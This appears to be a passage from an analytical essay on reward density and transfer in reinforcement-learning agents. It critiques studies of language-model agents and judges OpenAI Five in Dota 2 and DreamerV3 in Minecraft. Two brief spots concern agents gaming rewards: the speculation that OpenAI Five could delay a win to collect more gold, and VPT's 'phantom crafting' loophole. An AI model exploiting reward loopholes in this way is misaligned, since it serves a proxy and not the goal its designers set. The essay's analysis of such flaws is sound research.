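Wu and colleagues mention no repeat runs, so each figure apparently comes from a single training run. With 1,000 test trips, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the dense reward's lead over the success-only reward at 7B (62.8% against 60.9%) could be due to chance. The average for the questions weights all seven sets equally, although Bamboogle has only 125 questions. The dense-reward model's score on Bamboogle fell from 53.6% to 37.6%, which accounts for over two-fifths of its total loss. Without Bamboogle, the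 average loss is 3.3 points. The model's score fell on all seven sets, so an unlucky choice of questions is not a good explanation, but an unlucky training run might be.

In another experiment in the same study, Wu and colleagues trained the 3B model with the staged reward on 100 to 2,000 requests, always for about 155 updates. Its score on the questions stayed between 33.4% and 33.8% with up to 500 requests, then rose to 35.0% with 1,000 and fell to 32.2% with 2,000. They attribute the fall to over-optimising for travel planning, but that is hard to reconcile with the equal number of updates, since the model saw each request half as often with 2,000 requests as with 1,000. If the fall of 2.8 points is real, a model can lose transfer without a denser reward. But the fall may be due to chance, in which case most of the differences between rewards at 3B could be too, because they span only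 3.4 points.

The starting model mattered more than the reward. Averaged over the four rewards, reinforcement learning changed the score on the questions by +10.7 points for the 1.5B model, +2.4 for the 3B and −2.1 for the 7B. The smallest model probably still had a lot to learn about using tools. Imitating demonstrations had already raised the largest model's score from 18.1% to 41.9%, so the score had less room to rise and more room to fall. Someone who compared the final 36.7% with the original 18.1% would see impressive transfer and might credit reinforcement learning with a gain that came from the demonstrations.

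The rewards also differ in how much a model can learn from them. GRPO gives no learning signal on a request if all eight attempts get the same reward. A model with a 19.7% chance of success on every request would fail all eight attempts on about 17% of requests, and one with a 6.9% chance would do so on about 56%. Partial credit usually distinguishes between these failed attempts, so the same number of updates can change the model more. Even a repeatable loss of transfer under the dense reward might therefore come from learning more about travel planning rather than from density itself.

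### Losses under a sparse reward

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports widespread losses in performance in other environments, with rewards that gave almost no partial credit. Agents received 10 for success, 0 for failure and a penalty of 0.1 for an invalid action. Liu, Guan and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in one environment at a time and tested it in the others. ALFWorld involves household tasks, WebShop online shopping, Sokoban pushing a box to a target, and SciWorld laboratory experiments. The figures below are success rates for a model that had first learned from demonstrations, averaged over three training runs.

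| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them (starting model) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | – | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | – | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | – | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | – |

All twelve scores fell, while the score in the training environment rose by 20 to 61 points. With a second starting model, which had not learned from the demonstrations, four of six scores fell. Transfer can therefore fall without a dense reward. Some of the loss is forgetting, because the starting models had already been trained in some of the test environments.

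Liu and colleagues noticed that Sokoban and SciWorld, which did the least damage, require long plans and give the agent a lot of text to read at each step. They acknowledge that four environments are too few to establish a cause, so they tested the effect of the amount of text directly. In half of the training episodes, they added irrelevant details to what the agent read, such as the colour of a wall, and kept the goals, actions and rewards the same.

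Of 15 scores in other environments, 11 rose, three fell and one didn't change. The average gain was 2.8 points, and the largest was 9.8. This is direct evidence that what the agent sees in training can affect transfer even when the reward stays fixed. But changing what the agent sees is a partial remedy at best, since 14 of the 15 scores were still below the starting model's.

Having a model write out its reasoning before acting also leaves the reward unchanged, and in one case it had a much larger effect. A model trained on ALFWorld succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks when it wrote out its reasoning, but in only 1.0% when it was both trained and tested without doing so.

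*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with five environments, two of which give partial credit. The table shows how training in each environment changed the average score in the other four.

| Trained on | Reward | Change at 3B | Change at 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Partial credit | +6.3 | +4.8 |
| BabyAI | Partial credit | +1.4 | −3.2 |
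| SearchQA | Success only | +4.7 | +5.9 |
| ALFWorld | Success only | +4.9 | +3.1 |
| TextCraft | Success only | −0.7 | +6.7 |

At 3B, models trained in environments with partial credit transferred slightly better on average, but at 7B they transferred worse. The environments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the reward, but the table doesn't show that partial credit consistently reduces transfer. Most changes were gains, unlike in Liu and colleagues' study, perhaps because these models started without any warm-up and still had basic skills to learn.

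The worst result in the table comes from training on BabyAI, a grid world that lists the available actions at every step. The 7B model's score on WebShop dropped from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues think the model had come to depend on the list. If so, the loss was caused by environment shaping, which an inventory limited to the reward would leave out. But the 3B model's score on WebShop rose from 15.3% to 28.4% after the same training, so dependence on the list can't be the whole explanation.

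### Dense rewards that help in new conditions

In some experiments, the sparse reward harmed transfer more than the dense one. In *SA-VLA*, Pan, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a robot-control model in simulation and tested it with changed camera angles and starting positions. Their dense reward, unlike Wu and colleagues', came at every step. It measured how much closer the gripper had moved to the object, then how much closer the object had moved to its destination, and finally how far the gripper had moved away after letting go.

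The model succeeded 83.25% of the time before reinforcement learning, 83.0% after training with the dense reward and 77.5% after training with the sparse one. So the dense reward mainly prevented a loss. Pan and colleagues suggest that a sparse reward gives such noisy feedback that training overwrites what the model had already learned about space. They used only two random seeds. Training also included examples of the changed conditions, so this was not a pure test of transfer.

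*Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) trained language models to put the parts of a document back in order, then tested them on RULER, a separate benchmark for long texts. Partial credit and a reward for a perfect order gave similar results with a Llama model, but the perfect-order reward was clearly worse with a Qwen model.

The content of shaping rewards can also narrow an agent, because every agent trained with the same bonuses may pick up the same habits. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, studied this in Overcooked, a game where players cook and deliver soup together. Shaping rewards for actions such as filling a pot or picking up a dish can lead two agents to divide the work differently, even though they share the goal of delivering soup. The researchers trained ten groups of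 agents and took one from each. These ten agents then voted on every action while playing with unfamiliar partners, whose shaping rewards had random weights. The scores count only the game's own reward for deliveries.

| Kitchen | One agent | Ten, same shaping | Ten, random weights | Ten, evenly spread weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random3 | 20.6 | 67.4 | 85.6 | 131.4 |
| Random0_Medium | 15.0 | 36.2 | 49.3 | 58.7 |
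| Unident_S | 22.5 | 35.8 | 54.2 | 69.7 |

Voting alone accounts for a good part of the improvement, but varying the shaping raised the score further in every kitchen. All of these agents had dense rewards, so varying the rewards improved transfer without making them sparser. But the baseline used a single set of weights, and some of its disadvantage may come from a poor choice of those weights. Powell and colleagues also trained no agents on deliveries alone, so their results don't show whether varied shaping is better than none.

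### Many tasks and a simple reward

The other explanation for poor transfer is that the agent trained on too few kinds of situations. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels changed what the agent pursued, even though the reward stayed the same.

In 2017 Nicolas Heess and colleagues at DeepMind trained simulated bodies to move over terrain with hurdles, gaps and walls. The main reward was for forward progress, and the agents learned to jump and crouch without separate rewards for either. The reward was simple, and the variety in training came from the terrain. The reward was also dense, because agents received it at nearly every step as they moved forward, though people sometimes cite this work in favour of sparse rewards.

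*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) took this much further with XLand, a huge collection of generated 3D worlds and multiplayer games. The agents learned without human demonstrations and showed broad ability on games they had not trained on. In 2023, DeepMind's AdA agent, trained on a similar but larger range of tasks, could work out how to do unfamiliar tasks within a few attempts.

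These results show that reinforcement learning can produce broad skills when the tasks are varied enough, but variety may not have been enough on its own, because the designers also helped the agents in other ways. In XLand, the training program kept selecting new tasks to suit the agents' current behaviour, and each generation of agents learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous one. The held-out games also came from the same generator as the training games, so they were new to the agents but similar in kind to the games they had trained on.

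Research on language models offers some similar evidence. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 synthetic problems spread over four types of task. The model trained on synthetic problems did better on maths tests, although it had trained on fewer problems and none of them were maths. Since the two sets differed in origin as well as variety, the improvement may not be due to variety alone.

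Adding a single environment is less dependable. When Xi and colleagues trained a model on WebShop, its score on TextCraft, which it had not trained on, rose by 7 points. Training on a second environment as well brought the total gain to between 10 and 16 points. But a model trained on TextCraft scored 38.3% on WebShop, and further training on BabyAI reduced this to 23.0%. Training on BabyAI before SearchQA gave scores 15.6 points higher on TextCraft and 10.0 points higher on ALFWorld than training in the reverse order.

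The present evidence doesn't justify assuming that an agent will transfer poorly because its reward was dense, or well because it was sparse. There is better evidence that narrow training causes poor transfer, since changing only the situations an agent meets in training has repeatedly changed what carries over. But the experiments that compared rewards all used narrow tasks, so dense rewards might harm transfer only when the tasks are narrow.

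### Crossing reward density with task variety

To settle the question, researchers would have to vary both the reward and the number of training environments in one experiment. They could train copies of the same model on either one environment or four, with either a success-only reward or partial credit, and test them all in environments that none had seen. Every copy would get the same total number of training tasks and updates. The single-environment runs should not all use the same environment, so that an oddity such as BabyAI's list of actions doesn't decide the result.

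If partial credit narrows what a model learns, it should lower scores in unseen environments whether the model trained on one environment or four. If poor transfer comes from training on only one environment, models trained on four should score higher, with or without partial credit. If partial credit does harm only when a model trains on one environment, it should lower scores a lot in that case and little when the model trains on four.

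The researchers should also compare models at equal success on the training tasks, because models may learn more per update from one reward than from the other. Two more conditions would separate meanings of "dense" that the existing studies mix. One would give the same partial credit during the episode instead of at the end, and the other would vary the weights on that credit between tasks, as Powell and colleagues varied theirs between groups of agents.

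The experiment also needs enough runs. Suppose scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. To detect an overall effect of the reward or of variety, they need about eight runs for each of the four combinations, or 32 in total. To detect a 3-point difference in the reward's effect between narrow and varied training, they need about 32 runs per combination, or 128 in total. One of Wu and colleagues' standard runs with the 3B model took 176 GPU-hours. At that rate, the smaller experiment would take about 5,600 GPU-hours and the larger one about 22,500.

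## Two judgements worked through: Dota 2 and the Minecraft diamond

Few published successes come with every control and test described so far, so readers usually have to judge them by whichever ones the researchers ran. Two of the best-documented successes are OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, and DreamerV3, which learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human play to copy.

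### What OpenAI supplied

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. A game takes about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 decisions for an agent that acts on every fourth frame. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained copies of one network to control all five heroes. The network played 80% of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones.

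The task metric is winning. The reward had 21 terms, including these:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying one of the enemy's barracks | 6 |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 |
| Gaining 1,000 experience points | 2 |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Dying | −1 |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 |

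The reward for a kill is negative because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and the designers wanted to reduce the total reward. They subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's reward. They also multiplied every term except the one for winning by a factor that shrinks by 40% every ten minutes, because heroes are more powerful late in a game and so collect rewards much faster.

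OpenAI Five had a lot of other help. The network received about 16,000 numbers describing the game instead of a picture, and it got them all at once, while a human has to click to see some of that information. Hand-written scripts bought items, chose which abilities to improve, managed each hero's inventory and controlled the courier that delivers purchases. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and its games left out items that let a player control several units at once. In training, the designers randomly weakened a powerful monster called Roshan so that the agents could learn to kill it before they were strong enough to face it at full health. The designers used data from human games only to vary the items that heroes bought in training, not for the network to imitate.

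The designers wrote the reward at the start of the project from their knowledge of the game, and say they made only minor changes when new versions of Dota came out. Most designers report a much longer search for a reward. But the Dota designers added the penalty for being in the wrong place after noticing that all five heroes tended to stay together in one lane, and a later test suggested that the penalty hadn't been needed.

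The designers changed the learning settings and the environment far more often, over ten months of training. To check whether the agent's skill depended on this history, they trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final environment. Rerun needed two months and about a fifth of the computing power, and it won over 98% of its games against the first agent. The long history was therefore unnecessary once the designers knew what to build, though Rerun benefited from what they had learned while training the first agent.

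### Whether the reward still asked for a win

The health term avoids the flaw that kept the *Pokémon Red* agent in a cave. It rewards the change in health, so a hero loses as much by getting hurt as it gains by healing. Gold is more worrying, since a hero can keep collecting it until the game ends. After 40 minutes, the shrinking factor is 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, so another 1,000 gold earns 0.78, compared with 5 for winning. A team sure to win might still gain by delaying the win to collect more gold, and Berner and colleagues don't report a calculation that rules this out. They write that they modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping and that its guarantees do not apply.

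Return is also a poor measure of progress here. Because each team's reward is the other team's loss, the average return of an agent playing against itself is always zero, however good it becomes. OpenAI therefore tracked progress with TrueSkill, a rating based on wins against a fixed set of opponents. Shaped reward also did not always track winning. While looking for a bug, a team member set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero, and the altered network beat the original in about 55% of games while earning about the same shaped reward.

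### Training on wins alone

The most useful control for the claim about learning is a small experiment that based the reward only on whether the agent won or lost. The agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-written program that can beat beginners but not amateurs, and 0 for a random player. Self-play helps explain why such a sparse reward worked. Every finished game has a winner, so the reward arrives even when both sides play terribly.

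For this run, the designers also raised the discount factor, which lengthened the agent's time horizon from three minutes to about an hour. This made the comparison fairer, because with the shorter horizon, discounting would have shrunk the reward for a win 45 minutes away to less than a millionth of its value.

Berner and colleagues call the extra rewards important for successful training. The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that the agent learned much faster with them. It doesn't show whether rewarding wins alone would have been enough to train an agent that could beat champions. The version that beat champions had a rating of 254, about 99 points higher. A gap of 8.3 points means that the better agent wins about 80% of games, and 99 points is about twelve such gaps.

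The agent trained on wins seemed weak at the start of games but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. It therefore discovered some teamwork that no reward term described. But it still had the scripts, the data interface and the small pool of heroes, so we can't tell from this experiment how much those contributed.

### The champions and the public

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. The win is strong evidence for the claim about the task, provided the task is defined as Dota 2 with 17 heroes.

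The restriction mattered even before play began. Teams take turns choosing heroes, and OpenAI Five chose by searching through its predictions of who would win with each pair of line-ups. With 17 heroes there are about 4.9 million pairs, few enough to evaluate every one. With 117 there would be about 22 quadrillion, and Irpan (2019) pointed out that choosing from the full pool would require a learned method. OpenAI Five's estimate of its chance of winning the first game rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick.

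Two games against one team can't show whether an agent has weaknesses that a patient opponent could find. Players had already found several in OpenAI's earlier bot for one-on-one games. In one trick, which OpenAI described in 2017, a player repeatedly lured the computer-controlled soldiers into a chase until dozens had gathered. So OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days, partly to see whether people could exploit it too.

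OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some before the main game had started. Without those, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%, so the abandoned games hardly affect the win rate.

The 42 losses are more informative than the percentage. Of 3,193 teams, 29 won at least once. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. ONE Esports reports that the ten wins were consecutive and that the team kept using the same strategy, split-pushing, in which players spread out to attack several places at once. If every team had a 1% chance in each game, a streak of ten would be practically impossible. The team may have been exceptionally good, but its reliance on one strategy suggests that it had found a weakness it could exploit at will.

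The match and the public games are also evidence about transfer, because OpenAI Five had trained only against versions of itself. Human teams play differently, and OpenAI Five beat nearly all of those it faced. OpenAI also let it play alongside humans, which it had never practised, and was surprised at how well this worked. The trained agent was never tested with any of the other 100 heroes. In a separate experiment, training with 80 heroes slowed early learning by only about 20%. This is encouraging for the training method, but it doesn't show that an agent trained on 17 heroes could play an unfamiliar one.

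### Twelve items on the way to a diamond

Minecraft is a game about digging and building in a world of blocks. Diamonds lie deep underground, and a player needs a series of progressively better tools to reach and mine them. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) trained DreamerV3 on this task in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. DreamerV3 learns a *world model*, a network that predicts the consequences of actions, and trains its policy on sequences that the network generates.

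In each episode, the agent got a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of twelve items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. It also lost 0.01 for each heart of health lost and gained 0.01 for each one restored, so getting hurt and then healing gave no net reward.

The agent received a small image of the scene, exact counts of the items it was carrying, and the highest count of each item it had held so far. The highest counts indicated which milestones it had reached. It chose from 25 actions and could craft an item with a single action instead of moving things around a menu with the mouse.

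The researchers also made blocks break faster. Normally a player has to hold down a button for several seconds, or hundreds of steps, to break one. An untrained agent choosing at random among 25 actions would have to pick the same one about 400 times in a row, which has a probability of around 10⁻⁵⁶⁰. Hafner and colleagues argue that learning to hold down a button isn't what makes Minecraft an interesting challenge. That is reasonable, but anyone who cites the result should say that the agent played a modified game.

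The learner had little hidden tuning, because DreamerV3 used the same settings for Minecraft as for more than 150 other tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots. The milestones came from the existing MineRL competition and the faster block breaking came from earlier research, so neither was invented to suit this agent.

### All ten runs, one episode in 250

All ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) report in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, an earlier version of the paper, that the agents obtained diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes at the end of this training. The two figures are compatible. An episode lasts at most 36,000 steps, so each run had at least 2,700 episodes, and an agent with a 0.4% success rate would almost certainly find a diamond in at least one of them. Every run therefore produced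 an agent that could find diamonds but rarely did in any given episode.

The comparison with other learners is the best evidence for the claim about learning. The researchers trained three standard algorithms in the same modified game with the same milestones, and tuned two of them for Minecraft.

| Algorithm | Average return | Runs that found a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 9.1 | All |
| IMPALA | 7.1 | None |
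| Rainbow | 6.3 | None |
| PPO | 5.1 | None |

Some of the other algorithms got as far as the iron pickaxe. The milestone rewards and faster block breaking were therefore not enough by themselves to get the diamond, so DreamerV3's way of learning must have contributed something.

Every episode took place in a newly generated world, so the agent's training score also measures how well it performs in new worlds. Hafner and colleagues trained a new agent for each of the 150 other tasks, so those results show that the algorithm is widely useful, but not that the diamond-finding agent could do anything else. They could have tested that by running the trained agent at the normal block-breaking speed, or by changing a recipe and watching whether it adapted.

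### Is the list of milestones part of the task?

Hafner and colleagues call their reward sparse, and twelve rewards in up to 36,000 steps is very few. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) calls the same kind of reward "shaped" and measures success in a MineRL task by its total. Both descriptions can be right, since a reward can arrive rarely and still guide the agent along a route the designer chose.

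There are good reasons to treat the list as part of the task. The MineRL competition rewards these milestones, so reaching them is part of the benchmark. Minecraft's rules also require most of the steps, because a player can't mine a diamond without an iron pickaxe or make one without iron. The list leaves out a lot, including where to find iron, how to stay alive and how many planks are needed, and the agent has to collect some items several times before it can make the next. Each item earns a reward only once per episode and is useful for getting a diamond, so the rewards don't encourage the agent to do something else instead.

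On the other hand, someone who asks for a diamond has not mentioned a furnace. Working out that a furnace is necessary is a large part of the problem, and the list reveals this to the agent. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) divides the same task into ten milestones instead of twelve, and notes that a player need not complete them strictly in order. The game's rules may require most of the items, but a designer still decides which ones to reward.

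DreamerV3's discount factor shows how much the agent relied on the list of milestones. With γ = 0.997, a reward 20 minutes away, or 24,000 steps, shrinks to about 5 × 10⁻³² of its value. Even a reward five minutes away shrinks to about a hundred-millionth. If the diamond had been the only reward, it would therefore have had practically no influence on the agent's actions at the start of an episode. The milestones provided rewards close enough to influence those actions.

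*ARM-FM* (2025) gives some evidence of what happens without intermediate rewards. In Craftium, a 3D world inspired by Minecraft, a PPO agent rewarded only for a diamond made negligible progress. When the researchers added rewards from a reward machine generated by a language model, PPO consistently learned the whole sequence from wood to stone, iron and diamond. But PPO is a weaker learner than DreamerV3 in Minecraft, so its failure doesn't settle whether DreamerV3 would fail too.

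Which side is right depends on what someone says the agent achieved. If the claim is that it completed the MineRL milestones, the list is part of the task. But Hafner and colleagues say it collected diamonds "from scratch", and for that claim the list should count as help. The agent learned without human recordings, but the people who wrote the list had already worked out the plan. The missing control is a run that rewards only the diamond and uses a higher discount factor, like the one OpenAI used when it trained on wins.

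### Diamonds from human play and from pre-training

OpenAI's VPT (2022) also found diamonds, but with different help. It first learned from recordings of people playing, then improved by reinforcement learning. It used a mouse and keyboard, and blocks broke at the normal speed. According to Hafner and colleagues, VPT trained on 720 graphics processors for nine days, while DreamerV3 used one for the same time. Starting from human behaviour didn't remove the need to check the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a loophole in VPT's training, called "phantom crafting", that brought an immediate reward but kept the agent from getting more complex resources.

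*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which found diamonds using a mouse and keyboard without having practised in the game. It learned a world model from a fixed set of recorded play, then trained inside that model. Because the recordings contained examples of much of what it had to do, its success is weaker evidence than DreamerV3's that an agent can discover a solution, but stronger evidence that an agent can learn such a long task without trial and error in the real environment.

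When DreamerV3's results came out, Scientific American (2025) quoted the researcher Jeff Clune as saying that the ultimate challenge in Minecraft was killing the Ender Dragon. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that four agents based on a Google language model had diamonds within two hours and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. Their instructions about the game were a single paragraph stating the goal, with no milestones or rewards along the way.

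The run doesn't show that milestones are unnecessary, because the model already knew a lot about Minecraft from pre-training, very probably including every item on DreamerV3's list. The agents played by writing programs for a software library called Mineflayer, which gave them the exact position of nearby blocks, even behind solid rock, and planned their routes. Faldor and colleagues say that the run doesn't test whether the model could play a game it had never seen. The agents played on the Easy setting and died 605 times. Faldor and colleagues describe only this one run, so we don't know how often the team would succeed.

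| System | Source of the plan | How it played | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Rewards for twelve milestones | 25 actions, simple crafting, fast block breaking | Diamonds in 0.4% of episodes |
| VPT | Human play, then rewards | Mouse and keyboard | Diamonds |
| Dreamer 4 | Recorded play, then rewards in a world model | Mouse and keyboard | Diamonds |
| Gemini 4 Argon team | Pre-training | Programs with exact data about the game | Diamonds and the dragon, in one run |

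### The verdicts

OpenAI Five was far more reliable at its task than DreamerV3 was at its own, but the evidence comparing DreamerV3 with other learners is stronger. Neither system has a full-scale run in which the agent is rewarded only for the final goal, which is the largest gap in the evidence for both.

| Claim | OpenAI Five | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Probably true. *Missing:* shaped return against fixed opponents. | True: 9.1 of about 12, the highest of four algorithms. *Missing:* nothing essential. |
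| Task | True for Dota 2 with 17 heroes. *Missing:* matches with the full set. | True only occasionally: a diamond in one episode in 250. *Missing:* a reliable success rate at normal block-breaking speed. |
| Learning | Partly supported: wins alone taught it to beat a scripted program. *Missing:* the same run at full scale, with fewer scripts. | Partly supported: other learners failed with the same help. *Missing:* a reward for the diamond alone, with a suitable discount factor. |
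| Transfer | Supported for most human opponents, with a weakness that one team exploited repeatedly. *Missing:* unfamiliar heroes. | Supported for new worlds. *Missing:* changed rules or goals without further training. |
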